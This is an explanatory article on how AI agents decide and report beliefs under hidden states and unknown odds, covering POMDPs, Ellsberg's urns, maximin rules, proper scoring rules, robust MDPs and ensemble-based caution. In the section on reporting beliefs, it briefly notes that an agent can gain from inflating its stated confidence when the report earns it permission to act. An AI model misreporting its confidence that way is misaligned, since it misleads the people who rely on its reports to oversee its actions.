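# How AI agents act, and what they report, when unsure of the states that determine their reward

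## Hidden states, unknown odds and honest reports

Decision-making under uncertainty is the study of how agents choose when the result of a choice depends on facts they cannot observe. An agent is anything that takes in information and selects actions, such as a person at a betting table, a robot in a corridor, or a language model answering a question. Economists and statisticians developed much of the theory with people in mind, and computer scientists adapted it for machines. The field covers both what agents do and what they report about their own uncertainty. These reports matter because anyone relying on an agent often cannot see the hidden facts either, and may have little to go on besides the agent's stated confidence.

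Suppose an agent looks after a pump that has stopped. It can restart the pump or ask an engineer for help, but it cannot see the seal inside the pump. Restarting earns 10 points if the seal is good, but floods the room and loses 90 points if the seal is bad. Asking for help earns 0 points either way.

### Acting on a belief

The usual vocabulary comes from the Markov decision process, or MDP. A *state* describes the world at one moment in enough detail that knowing the earlier history would not improve predictions of what comes next. An *action* is something the agent can do. For each pair of state and action, a transition function T gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function R gives the expected immediate *reward* as a number. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action for every situation the agent may face. The agent aims to collect as much reward as it can over time,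 often with later rewards discounted. A *learned agent* gets its policy from a training procedure that adjusts the parameters of a program, typically a neural network, so that its actions earn more reward.

In an MDP the agent always sees the state. The pump agent does not, so its problem is a *partially observable* Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) took this model from operations research and developed it for artificial intelligence. A POMDP adds to an MDP a set of possible observations and an observation function O, which gives the probability of each observation after a given action and resulting state.

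The seal is *reward-relevant* because the reward for restarting depends on it. Many other hidden features, such as the colour of the pipe behind the wall, don't affect the reward, so the agent can ignore them. A reward-relevant state can also concern the agent's own output rather than the outside world. For a language model that earns a point for each correct answer, the reward-relevant state is whether its answer is right.

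Since the agent cannot condition its choice on the state, it conditions on a *belief*, a probability distribution over the possible states. Write p for the pump agent's probability that the seal is good. Restarting then has an expected reward of

10p − 90(1 − p) = 100p − 90,

which beats the 0 from asking only when p exceeds 0.9. With a gain G and a loss L the threshold is L / (G + L). An agent that is 80% sure of the seal should therefore ask for help, and no dislike of risk enters into it, only the lopsided stakes. The same case shows why a belief has to be a whole distribution. Kaelbling and colleagues consider the simpler option of storing just the most probable state and reject it as insufficient in general. At p = 0.8 the most probable state is "good", and an agent that acted on that alone would lose 10 points on average.

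Beliefs change with evidence. If the agent held belief b, took action a and then observed o, Bayes' rule gives its new probability for each state s′:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b).

The sum gives the probability of each state after the action, the factor O weights it by how likely the observation is in that state, and the denominator makes the results add up to 1. Suppose the pump has a gauge that reads steady with probability 0.9 when the seal is good and 0.2 when it is bad. Reading the gauge doesn't change the pump, so only the weighting changes the belief. A steady reading raises the belief that the seal is good from 0.8 to 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.04), or about 0.947, and the agent restarts. An unsteady reading lowers it from 0.8 to one third, and the agent asks.

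Kaelbling and colleagues work through a case with movement as well. A robot stands in a row of four squares. The third is the goal, and the other three look identical. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes in the opposite direction, and a move into a wall leaves the robot where it was. The robot starts with equal belief in the three non-goal squares, moves east and does not see the goal. Its belief is now 0.1 for square one and 0.45 each for squares two and four. After it moves east again and still does not see the goal, these probabilities are 0.1, 0.164 and 0.736. The robot has learned a good deal about its position from not seeing the goal.

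Without the gauge, an agent at 0.8 gets 0 by asking for help. With it, the agent restarts after a steady reading, which comes 76% of the time and leaves an expected gain of about 4.7 points. Reading the gauge before deciding is therefore worth about 3.6 points, and the agent should do it if it loses fewer points than that by taking the reading. In a POMDP, any action may change the world and may bring information, and the best policy weighs both effects together, so actions that gather information don't need a separate category.

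A correctly computed belief contains everything in the agent's history that bears on its future reward, but exact beliefs become intractable in large problems, so Rodriguez, Parr and Koller trained agents on approximate ones. Many learned agents have no explicit belief, only a network whose internal activity depends on what it has seen. An outsider then has to infer the belief from the agent's choices or ask the agent for a number. Both methods require assumptions. For example, an observer can infer a belief above 0.9 from a restarted pump only if the agent maximises expected reward and faces the payoffs the observer assumes.

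So far the pump agent has been unsure only of the state. Kaelbling and colleagues make this assumption explicit by giving their planner "a complete and correct model of the world dynamics and a reward structure". Real agents can also be unsure of the model (how often a pump with a bad seal gives a steady reading) or of the reward function (whether the owner counts a flood as −90 or −900). It helps to separate these kinds of uncertainty, because evidence about one may be useless for another. The agent can't learn the penalty for a flood from gauge readings, yet the penalty changes the threshold for a restart. At −900 the agent needs a belief above 0.989, so the belief of 0.947 that justified a restart at −90 is no longer enough.

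A standard way to bring these doubts back into the POMDP is to treat the unknown quantity as part of the hidden state. An agent that gives equal weight to flood costs of 90 and 900, and cannot find out more, can plan with the average of 495 and a threshold of about 0.98. The method works whenever the agent has a probability for each possibility, but sometimes the agent has no such probabilities.

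### When the odds are unknown

Suppose the maintenance records are sparse and the pump agent can say only that the probability of a good seal is between 0.85 and 0.97. Restarting is worth −5 on average at the bottom of that range and +7 at the top. An agent that takes the midpoint, 0.91, expects +1 and restarts. With the same evidence, an agent that guards against the worst probability in the range compares −5 with 0 and asks for help.

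In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished *risk*, where the probabilities are known, as with a fair die, from *ambiguity*, or Knightian uncertainty, where they are unknown. The statistician Leonard Savage later gave a powerful argument that this distinction makes no difference to choice. He showed that anyone whose preferences obey a short list of postulates behaves as if a single probability distribution, a *prior*, covered every event. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) responded with bets on which many reasonable people violate those postulates.

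His first problem has two urns of 100 balls, each ball red or black. The bettor knows that Urn II holds exactly 50 of each colour but does not know the mix in Urn I. When people bet $100 on a colour within either urn, they are typically indifferent between red and black. When they choose between urns, most prefer Urn II both for a bet on red and for a bet on black. Let r be the bettor's probability of drawing red from Urn I. Preferring Urn II for red requires r < 1/2, while preferring it for black requires 1 − r < 1/2, or r > 1/2, so no value of r is consistent with both preferences.

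The second problem uses one urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Ellsberg offers a choice between bets I and II, then between bets III and IV. The last column gives the expected prize as the number of black balls varies from 0 to 60.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow | Expected prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 | $33 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 | $0 to $67 |
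| III | $100 | $0 | $100 | $33 to $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 | $67 |

People very often prefer bet I to bet II and bet IV to bet III. Preferring I implies that red is more probable than black. Yellow pays $100 under both III and IV, so its probability cancels, and preferring IV implies that black is more probable than red. The argument does not depend on the size of the prize or on attitudes to risk. The choices violate Savage's *sure-thing principle*, by which an outcome that pays the same under two options should not affect the choice between them.

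Ellsberg collected these answers informally from people who included leading economists and statisticians, and he acknowledged that the conditions were "absolutely nonexperimental". The answers still carry weight because a number of the respondents, including Savage himself, thought the conflict over and kept their choices. The preference for known odds was also strong enough that many subjects would still rather bet on red from Urn II when it held 49 red balls and 51 black.

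Later experiments suggest a weaker and less uniform tendency, so human behaviour gives an AI agent no single rule to copy. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) analysed an earlier experiment in which 154 subjects divided money among three assets. One asset had a known one-third probability of paying off, and the other two split the remaining two thirds in an unknown proportion, as in Ellsberg's urn. The average subject was only mildly averse to ambiguity. A model that puts extra weight on the worse of the uncertain payoffs was the better fit for 42.9% of subjects, and a model with one fixed set of probabilities was the better fit for 44.8%.

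The best-known rule for choosing without a single prior is *maximin expected utility*, which Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, derived from axioms about preferences. An agent using it holds a set C of priors and values an option f at

J(f) = min { ∫ u(f) dP : P ∈ C }.

Here f assigns an outcome to each state, u measures how good the outcome is, and the integral is the expected utility of f under the prior P. The agent calculates each option's expected utility under every prior in C and picks the option whose lowest value is highest. In the three-colour urn, suppose that C includes every mix of black and yellow and that utility is proportional to money. Then bet I is worth $33 under this rule and bet II $0, while bet IV is worth $67 and bet III $33. The agent therefore picks I and IV, as people usually do.

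The two main axioms are *certainty independence* and *uncertainty aversion*. The first, a weaker form of an older condition, requires that mixing two options with the same sure thing never reverse the preference between them. The second requires that an agent indifferent between two options like a mixture of them at least as much as either. If the agent rules out no proportion of red to black in Urn I, a bet on either colour has a worst-case chance of winning of 0. But if a fair coin decides which colour the agent bets on, the chance of winning is one half whatever the urn contains. The mixture hedges against not knowing the odds, and an agent with a single prior would see no benefit in it. Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that an agent satisfies these two axioms, together with ordinary requirements such as consistent ordering, if and only if it chooses as if by the formula above for some u and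 some set C.

"Worst case" here means the lowest *expectation* in the set, not the worst outcome. The worst outcome of restarting the pump is −90 however good the evidence, so an agent that considered only the worst outcome would never restart it. A maximin agent restarts it once the bottom of its probability range rises above 0.9. With a range from 0.92 to 0.97, its lowest expectation is +2, so it restarts the pump. The width of the set therefore determines how cautious the agent is. In the theorem, the set is derived from the agent's own preferences, but Gilboa and Schmeidler note a second reading in which C contains the distributions that are possible in a statistical problem. Anyone who builds such an agent has to choose what goes into this *ambiguity set*, and a careless choice can make the agent reckless or useless.

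Ellsberg proposed a compromise between the midpoint and the worst case, a weighted average of ρ times the expected value under the agent's best estimate plus 1 − ρ times the lowest expected value it considers reasonable, where ρ measures confidence in the estimate. For the pump, with the midpoint as the best estimate, the average is ρ · 1 + (1 − ρ) · (−5) = 6ρ − 5, so the agent restarts only if ρ is above five sixths. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* pairs the maximin rule with a stricter standard, under which one option counts as at least as good as another only if it does at least as well under every prior in the set. That standard doesn't rank the pump agent's options, because restarting is better at 0.97 and asking is better at 0.85. Maximin picks one even though the evidence leaves the choice open, and whether it is rational to do so is disputed.

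Ellsberg writes that his cautious chooser does not expect the worst, but acts as though it were somewhat more likely than he thinks it is. This makes it harder to infer beliefs from behaviour. If an agent asks for help with the pump, an observer cannot tell from that choice alone whether the agent believes the seal is 85% likely to be good or has a best estimate of 91% but distrusts it.

### Reporting a belief

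An alternative is to ask the agent for its probability. The agent may report a probability that differs from what it believes, and its belief may itself be inaccurate.

An agent is *calibrated* if the confidence it reports matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the statements to which it assigns a confidence of 0.7 are true, and likewise at every other level. Calibration is a property of many reports, so a single answer can't be calibrated or miscalibrated. A calibrated agent can also be dishonest. If an agent privately believes 0.9 in cases where it is right 70% of the time, reporting 0.7 would make it calibrated but misstate its belief. Calibrated reports can also be uninformative. A model that answers 70% of questions correctly and attaches 0.7 to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help users tell right answers from wrong ones. Forecasters therefore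 also want *sharpness*, meaning forecasts more specific than the overall average, and the statistician Gneiting notes that scoring rules address both qualities at once.

A *scoring rule* assigns a number to a probability report once the truth is known. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule *proper* if a forecaster maximises her expected score by reporting the distribution she believes, and *strictly proper* if no other report does as well. A rule that gives every report a score of zero is proper but not strictly proper, because all reports do equally well. Many authors treat scores as losses, as scoringrules' *The theory of proper scoring rules* does, so that the forecaster minimises her expected score instead. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), such rules became a principled way to assess probability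 forecasts during the 1970s, with applications in meteorology, economics and psychology, and Savage used them as a foundation for subjective probability.

The simplest strictly proper rule for a yes-or-no question is the *Brier score*. If the agent reports q, its loss is (1 − q)² when the statement is true and q² when it is false. An agent whose real belief is p then expects to lose

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

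The first term on the right does not depend on the report. The second is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so the agent minimizes its expected loss only by reporting its true belief. An agent whose belief is 0.7 expects a loss of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 if it reports 0.7, and 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25 if it reports 0.9.

A scoring rule can easily lack this property. The next table gives the expected loss of the same agent, with belief 0.7, under three rules: the Brier score, the logarithmic score (minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened) and the absolute difference between the report and the truth.

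| Report | Brier | Logarithmic | Plain distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |

If a report is scored by its plain distance from the outcome, an agent whose confidence is 0.7 does best by claiming certainty. Under the two proper rules, the logarithmic score and the Brier score, it does best by reporting 0.7. A claim of certainty risks an unlimited loss under the logarithmic score but a loss of at most 1 under the Brier score. Reporting 0.72 instead of 0.7 adds only 0.0004 to the expected Brier loss. *Inflation*, which means reporting more confidence than the agent has, can therefore benefit the agent when a report brings it something besides a score, such as permission to act.

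The definition of a proper rule also assumes that the agent has one belief to report. Suppose a pump agent scored with the Brier score has a probability range of 0.85 to 0.97 and minimises its worst expected loss over that range. For any report above one half, the worst loss occurs at the lowest probability, so the agent reports 0.85. An agent with the same range that plans with the midpoint reports 0.91. An owner who restarts pumps at any confidence above 0.9 would restart this one if told 0.91 and call the engineer if told 0.85, although both agents have seen the same records and neither has lied.

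## A bridge that may not hold: planning for the worst model

An agent can either sprint or crawl across a bridge. It loses 1 point for sprinting, 20 for crawling and 1,000 for falling, and gains 100 for reaching the far side. The bridge is either benign or adversarial, and the agent cannot see which. Crawling always succeeds, but sprinting succeeds only on a benign bridge and ends in a fall on an adversarial one. Ganguly and Křetínský (2026) call this problem the Ambiguous Bridge in *Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* and use it to illustrate a planner that becomes more cautious the less it knows.

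Let p be the agent's probability that the bridge is benign. Crawling is worth −20 + 100 = 80 on either type. Sprinting has an expected reward of

−1 + 100p − 1000(1 − p) = 1100p − 1001,

which exceeds 80 when p is above 1081/1100, or about 0.983. The pump's threshold formula gives the same number, with a gain of 19 points over crawling on a benign bridge and a loss of 1,081 on an adversarial one. So an agent that only maximises expected reward already crawls unless the chance of an adversarial bridge is below about 1 in 58.

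### A penalty for being unsure

Ganguly and Křetínský add a second layer of caution. Their planner first averages over the two types to get a probability for each outcome. It then imagines an adversary that can shift those probabilities by a limited amount, and it values each action at the worst result of such a shift. The limit is β · H(p), where β is a constant that the designer chooses (1 in this example) and H is the entropy of the belief:

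H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

Entropy is zero when the agent is sure of the type and reaches its maximum, about 0.693, when p is one half. The size of a shift is its *Wasserstein distance*, which is the amount of probability moved multiplied by how far it moves. The bridge has only two outcomes, the goal and the fall, at a distance of 1. The adversary can therefore add up to H(p) to the probability of falling, and each unit of probability that it moves costs the agent 1,100 points. The penalised values are

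sprint: 1100 · max(0, p − H(p)) − 1001

crawl: 80 − 1100 · H(p).

When p is larger than H(p), sprinting beats crawling by 1100p − 1081. The entropy cancels, so the threshold is still 1081/1100. When p is smaller than H(p), sprinting is worth −1,001 and crawling is worth at least −682, so the agent crawls.

| Belief p | Entropy | Sprint, expected | Sprint, penalised | Crawl, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
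| 0.50 | 0.693 | −451 | −1,001 | −682 |
| 0.85 | 0.423 | −66 | −531 | −385 |
| 1081/1100 | 0.087 | 80 | −16 | −16 |
| 0.99 | 0.056 | 88 | 26 | 18 |
| 0.998 | 0.014 | 97 | 81 | 64 |

The penalised values in the first four rows match the ones that Ganguly and Křetínský give. The last row follows from the same formulas.

The penalty on crawling is odd, because crawling succeeds on both types of bridge and doubt about the type shouldn't matter. It appears because a Wasserstein adversary can move probability to any outcome, including one that neither type allows. Ganguly and Křetínský want this property for safety. They compare it with a limit based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another common measure of how distributions differ, under which the adversary can't give any probability to an outcome that the planner considers impossible. In their example of a cliff whose catastrophic outcome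 has zero probability in the planner's model, the unpenalised value is +57.5. With a limit of 0.25, the worst case is −345 under the Wasserstein distance and only −3.4 under the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The protection is useful if the planner's model omits a real danger, but on the bridge it makes the safe action look dangerous. If β is above about 1.42, still within the permitted range, the formulas even favour sprinting for an agent with p = 0.5, because the adversary can make the agent fall whether it crawls or sprints, and sprinting itself takes less away from the reward.

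Ganguly and Křetínský note that the threshold would move if the two actions faced different ambiguity, but they do not work out a case. Suppose that only sprinting is ambiguous. Crawling is then worth 80 again, and the agent sprints only if

p − H(p) > 1081/1100,

which requires p to be above about 0.998. The agent now tolerates a chance of roughly 1 in 470 that the bridge is adversarial, instead of 1 in 58. The constant β also starts to matter: halving it to 0.5 lowers the threshold to about 0.996. An agent with a belief of 0.99 sprints if both actions carry the penalty (26 against 18) and crawls if only sprinting does (26 against 80). Its belief and the stakes are the same in both cases, so the designer's choice of what to treat as ambiguous decides what it does.

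For problems with two outcomes, Ganguly and Křetínský prove that the penalised value equals a *conditional value-at-risk*, the average over a worst fraction of the outcomes. At p = 0.99 that fraction is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.056), or about 15%, so the agent judges sprinting by the average of its worst 15% of results. If the chance of a catastrophe stays fixed while the entropy shrinks, the fraction grows towards 100%. On the bridge, the chance of a fall also shrinks, and the fraction drops from about 26% at p = 0.85 to 12% at p = 0.998. The agent still returns to maximising expected reward as it becomes sure that the bridge is benign, because the adversary's limit shrinks to zero.

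Ganguly and Křetínský also prove lower and upper bounds on the planner's value. The lower bound is the value for a planner whose adversary keeps the largest possible limit forever, and the upper bound is the average value for an agent that knows the type. On the bridge these bounds are about −682 and 99. They apply to calculated values and do not limit the outcome of a particular crossing. They have not tested the planner on a large problem, and the exact algorithm is feasible only when there are few types.

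A more basic worry is that entropy may be the wrong measure of caution, because it depends on how evenly an agent spreads its belief rather than on how good its evidence is. One agent may have p = 0.5 because half of the thousands of bridges it has inspected were adversarial, and another because it knows nothing about bridges. The first faces risk in Knight's sense and the second faces ambiguity, yet both get the same penalty. If an agent is confident but wrong, its belief has low entropy, so the penalty gives it almost no protection.

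### Robust Markov decision processes

The bridge involves a single choice. For longer tasks, researchers use a *robust MDP*, in which the transition probabilities can be anything in an ambiguity set 𝒫. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026), in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, state the objective as

max over policies π of min over models P in 𝒫 of E[ r₀ + λr₁ + λ²r₂ + … ],

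where rₜ is the reward at step t and λ, a number below 1, discounts later rewards. This is maximin expected utility applied to whole policies.

Planners usually solve an ordinary MDP by *value iteration*. They keep an estimate v(s) of the future reward from each state and repeatedly improve it by looking one step ahead. The robust version adds a minimum to each step:

v(s) ← max over a of min over P in 𝒫(s, a) of Σₛ′ P(s′) [ r(s, a, s′) + λ v(s′) ].

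Here 𝒫(s, a) is the set of possible next-state probabilities for action a in state s. In the bridge example, v is 100 at the goal and −1,000 after a fall. One such step without discounting gives the penalised values in the table. In longer problems, the estimates converge at a geometric rate.

Taking the minimum inside each step assumes that the adversary can choose the probabilities for every state and action separately. This assumption is called *(s, a)-rectangularity*, and it can make an agent too cautious. Suppose there are two bridges in a row, with the same rewards as before, and a wind that weakens the first bridge if it blows from the west or the second if it blows from the east. Sprinting over the weakened bridge fails with probability 0.03, and every other crossing is safe. Sprinting over both bridges is worth about 65 in either wind, and crawling over both is worth 60, so an agent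 that plans for the worse of the two winds should sprint. A rectangular planner lets the adversary weaken each bridge as the agent crosses it. It therefore values sprinting at only 33 and crawls, even though no wind weakens both bridges.

A weaker assumption, *s-rectangularity*, makes the adversary choose separately for each state but lets the set link the actions within a state, for example by giving the adversary one budget to divide among them. Ho and colleagues say that s-rectangularity typically leads to better policies when the set comes from data. Under this assumption, the best policy may have to randomise, for the same reason that a coin toss helps a bettor facing Ellsberg's urn.

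Neither assumption allows links between states, like the wind that connects the two bridges. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) note in *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* that without rectangularity, robust value iteration may converge to a number other than the true worst-case value. Computing the true value is NP-hard in general, even for a fixed policy, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case, and most computer scientists expect that none exists.

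Finding the worst model can be hard even when the agent has nothing to decide. In a small example, roads join some pairs of towns on a map. A lottery draws a town, then draws again with the same unknown probabilities, and the agent loses 1 point if a road joins the two towns. If k is the size of the largest group of towns in which roads join every pair, the worst lottery spreads its probability evenly over such a group, and the expected loss is 1 − 1/k, by a theorem of Motzkin and Straus. Computing the worst-case loss therefore gives k, and finding k is a classic NP-hard problem. Under rectangularity, the second draw may use different probabilities from the first, so the adversary can pick two joined towns, one for each draw, and the loss is 1, which is easy to compute but too pessimistic.

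Some non-rectangular sets are easier to plan with. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) shows that the general hardness result does not cover sets that use an Lp norm to limit deviation from a central model. For several common s-rectangular sets, Ho and colleagues reduce the time for a robust step to a logarithmic factor above that of an ordinary one. Most planners therefore accept the extra pessimism of rectangular sets in exchange for speed.

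### When the state is hidden as well

In a robust MDP, the agent sees the state and is unsure only of the model, while in a *robust POMDP* it is unsure of both. Some versions let the adversary pick new probabilities at every step. Latha, Reji and colleagues (2026) study this case in *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* and show that it is undecidable whether an agent can reach a target with at least a given probability, meaning that no algorithm can answer correctly in every case. Planning over an unlimited horizon is already undecidable for ordinary POMDPs, so robustness is not the only cause.

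Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2025) use a less pessimistic version in *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs*. A *hidden-model POMDP* is a finite family of POMDPs with the same states, actions and observations but different transitions and rewards. The adversary picks one member at the start and can't change it later, so the agent can learn about the model as it acts. Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Environment POMDPs* that such families arise, for example, when experts disagree about how a system works. In their version, the observation probabilities may also differ between members.

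In one small example, an agent has to cross a grid to an exit without hitting an obstacle, which may be in any of three locations. The agent can't see its own position, only sense whether its current row contains the obstacle, and wind sometimes blows it south. Galesloot and colleagues computed the best policy for each location. Each policy worked well for its own location, but with the obstacle in at least one of the others, the agent hit it at least once on average. With a robust policy that had two memory states, the agent used the sensor to work out which location held the obstacle, and its chance of hitting it was at most about 2% in all three cases.

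These policies are *finite-state controllers*. A controller has a few memory nodes, and the current node and observation determine the probabilities of the next action and the next node. To find a good one, the algorithm repeats two steps:

1. It finds the member of the family in which the current controller earns least. Checking the members one by one would take too long in large families, so a verification tool works on a compressed model that merges transitions shared by many members.
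2. It adjusts the controller's probabilities in ten small steps, each in the direction that most increases expected reward in that worst member.

Improving the controller for one model in the family can make it worse for another, so the worst-case value sometimes drops between rounds. The algorithm therefore keeps the controller with the best worst-case value so far. That controller may not be the best possible, but its worst-case value over the family is known.

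Galesloot and colleagues compared this method with two existing POMDP solvers, each used in two ways. The first was to solve every member of the family separately and keep the policy with the best worst case. The second was the standard Bayesian treatment, which makes the model part of the hidden state and solves a single large POMDP in which each member is equally likely at the start. The full families were too large for the existing solvers, so the researchers gave each solver one hour and a random subset of ten members, and repeated this for ten subsets. The table shows worst-case performance over the full family, scaled so that the new method scores 1 when it uses the whole family. Lower scores are worse.

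| Benchmark | Members | Best existing method, ten members | New method, ten members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles(10,2) | 81 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Network | 140 | 1.07 | 1.02 |
| Avoid | 1,600 | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| Rover | about 6,000 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Obstacles(8,5) | about 12,000 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| DPM | about 131,000 | 0.64 | 0.91 |

With the whole family available, the new method was clearly ahead on the three largest benchmarks, partly because it had access to more members. When both methods had the same ten members, the new method led by only about 0.03 on Rover and Obstacles(8,5) and was behind on Network, though it had a large lead on DPM. On Avoid, it did better with ten members than with all 1,600, perhaps because checking the whole family took too much of the hour.

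The comparison also scores every policy by its worst case, which the Bayesian policies were not designed to maximise. On one subset of Obstacles(8,5), the Bayesian policy with the better average did worse in its worst case. The results therefore show that the method is good at finding robust policies. The value of a robust policy depends on how plausible the worst model in the set is.

*Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies deep reinforcement learning to the same problem and keeps the worst-case criterion.

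### Is the worst case too cautious?

Critics of robust planning usually object that it gives up reward in likely models to guard against unlikely ones. How much it gives up depends mainly on the ambiguity set, the set of models the plan must guard against. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), a set of introductory notes, describes a common way to build this set. The designer estimates the transition probabilities from data, chooses a distance, and includes every model within that distance of the estimate.

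Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, argue that the standard choices are much too large. Many planners use Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far observed frequencies stray from true probabilities. For an action with two outcomes and n observations, it gives a set of all models whose absolute differences from the observed frequencies add up to at most

√( (2/n) ln(4/δ) ),

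where δ is the accepted chance that the set misses the true model.

Suppose that an agent has sprinted over n similar bridges without falling, and that the rate of falls is unknown. It should sprint again if that rate is below 19/1100, or about 1.7%. The number of safe crossings it needs first can be worked out for different rules, with δ at 5%:

| Rule | Safe crossings needed |
|---|---|
| Expected rate of falls, starting from a uniform prior | 56 |
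| Worst rate in a 95% Bayesian set, same prior | 171 |
| Worst rate in a 95% Hoeffding set | about 7,300 |

The last two rules give the same nominal guarantee, but the one based on Hoeffding's inequality needs over 40 times as much experience because that inequality is very loose when falls are rare. An exact non-Bayesian bound needs 172 crossings, so the gap isn't due to an advantage of Bayesian methods. A Bayesian set does have an advantage when the designer has real prior knowledge, but it does worse when the prior is wrong.

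Petrik and Russell also identify a less obvious source of excess caution. A set that contains the true model with 95% confidence protects every policy and every possible estimate of future reward at once, but the agent needs protection only for the policy it will use. Their algorithm, RSVF, alternates between solving the robust MDP and rebuilding the sets to protect only the estimates it has come across. They tested it on simulated data, with a guarantee that was allowed to fail 5% of the time. In a problem with a single decision, the guarantee failed 5% of the time with RSVF and never failed with Hoeffding sets or ordinary Bayesian sets. In two full MDPs, it never failed with any of the robust methods, so even RSVF was more cautious than necessary.

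A *quantile criterion* replaces the set of models with a probability distribution over models. The agent finds the expected return that each policy would reach or exceed with, say, 95% probability, and picks the policy for which that return is highest. For the bridge this again requires 171 safe crossings, because a lower rate of falls always means more reward. In larger problems the criterion can be less cautious than planning for the worst case over separate sets for each state and action, because those sets have to allow for errors in many places at once. But it ignores how bad the remaining 5% of models are, which matters when the penalty for a fall is 1,000.

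Other replies keep the set of models but change how the agent uses it. Several policies can tie for the best worst-case value but differ under other models. For example, two routes might both be worth 80 in the worst model, while one of them is worth 95 in a milder model. In *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025) give an algorithm that breaks such ties in favour of a policy that also does as well as possible under less hostile models. The algorithm takes little extra computation and keeps the worst-case guarantee. It can't help when the cautious policy is strictly better in the worst case, as crawling is at a belief of 0.99 if only sprinting is ambiguous.

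Beard, Butts and Gu (2023), in *Feeling Optimistic?*, give up some of the guarantee. Their planner values an action at

(1 − w) · lowest expected value + w · highest expected value,

where the user sets the weight w between 0 (fully robust) and 1 (fully optimistic). At a belief of 0.99 on the bridge, with only sprinting ambiguous, sprinting has a lowest value of 26 and a highest of 99. An agent using this rule would sprint if w were above about 0.74.

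Beard and colleagues tested the planner in a simulation of a sailing boat with a damaged rudder, on a 40-by-40 grid with shifting winds and reefs along the edges. Each planner could draw 500 samples from the simulator. With a moderate w, the new planner earned up to about 10% more reward than UCT, a standard search method that averages over sampled outcomes. Both extremes did worse. The fully robust setting earned less reward, and the fully optimistic one took too many risks. Robust planning did not always make the boat safer, either. The boat almost never hit the reefs under UCT or under the new planner with w = 0, but it often got stuck there under GBOP, an existing robust planner. Beard and colleagues suspect that GBOP's confidence intervals carried too little information, because the winds varied so much that the planner rarely encountered the same situation twice.

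## Agents trained to be cautious about what they have not seen

A robust planner needs a designer to choose its ambiguity set, which is hard when nobody can foresee what the agent will meet. Some researchers have instead tried to train agents to be cautious, so that they learn to notice unfamiliar situations and treat them differently.

### Marbles of a new colour

Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, developed one such method in *Beyond Bayes-optimality*. They started from *meta-training*, in which an agent with a memory practises on many tasks. At the start of each episode, the training program draws a task at random and clears the agent's memory. The agent must then work out which task it has from what it observes. It is trained to maximise its average reward over all the tasks.

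Earlier research had shown that a fully trained agent of this kind behaves like an ideal Bayesian. It acts as if it had a prior that matched the frequency of each task in training, updated that prior with evidence, and chose the action with the highest value of

Q(a) = Σ_θ p(θ) Σₒ p_θ(o | a) r(o),

where θ is a task, o is an outcome and r(o) is its reward. The formula contains only one prior, so the agent is *ambiguity-neutral*. Suppose that in training a blue marble was worth −1, 0 or +1 equally often. The agent then gives an urn of blue marbles a value of 0 and is indifferent between it and an urn of white marbles that are always worth 0. A maximin agent that thinks blue marbles might all be worth −1 would choose the white ones. If a colour never occurred in training, the network still produces a value for it, and the agent acts on that value as it would on any other.

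Grau-Moya and colleagues also trained agents to avoid risk, but risk aversion is no substitute for caution about the unknown. They trained these agents in an environment that made bad outcomes more likely. It drew each outcome with probability proportional to T(o | a) · e^(βV(o)), where T is the normal probability and V is the agent's own estimate of the outcome's value. With β = −1, an urn of five green marbles (+1 each) and five red ones (−1 each) yields green only 12% of the time, so its average value falls from 0 to −0.76. Most of the time, agents trained with this setting chose an urn of known, identical marbles over gambles whose odds they knew exactly. To be cautious only about ambiguity, an agent needs some sign that it does not know the odds.

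For this sign, Grau-Moya and colleagues used disagreement within an *ensemble*, a group of networks that learn the same task separately. They trained the full agent in three steps:

1. They trained 20 agents on urns of red, white and green marbles. The agents practised on the same kinds of urn but started from different random parameters.
2. They froze these agents and added a *top policy*, which makes the actual choice. It does not see the marbles. For each urn it receives the mean and standard deviation of the 20 agents' values, and it also has its own memory and a record of its last action and reward.
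3. They trained the top policy on urns that could also contain blue marbles, with a reward for blue that they had picked in advance.

After the first step, the 20 agents nearly agree on the value of any urn of known colours, because training has pushed them all towards the same correct answer. Training never corrected their values for blue marbles, so these depend on the random starting parameters and differ between agents. In the third step, the top policy can learn only what tends to happen when the ensemble disagrees. If blue marbles lose points, it learns to avoid options on which the ensemble disagrees, whatever colour causes the disagreement.

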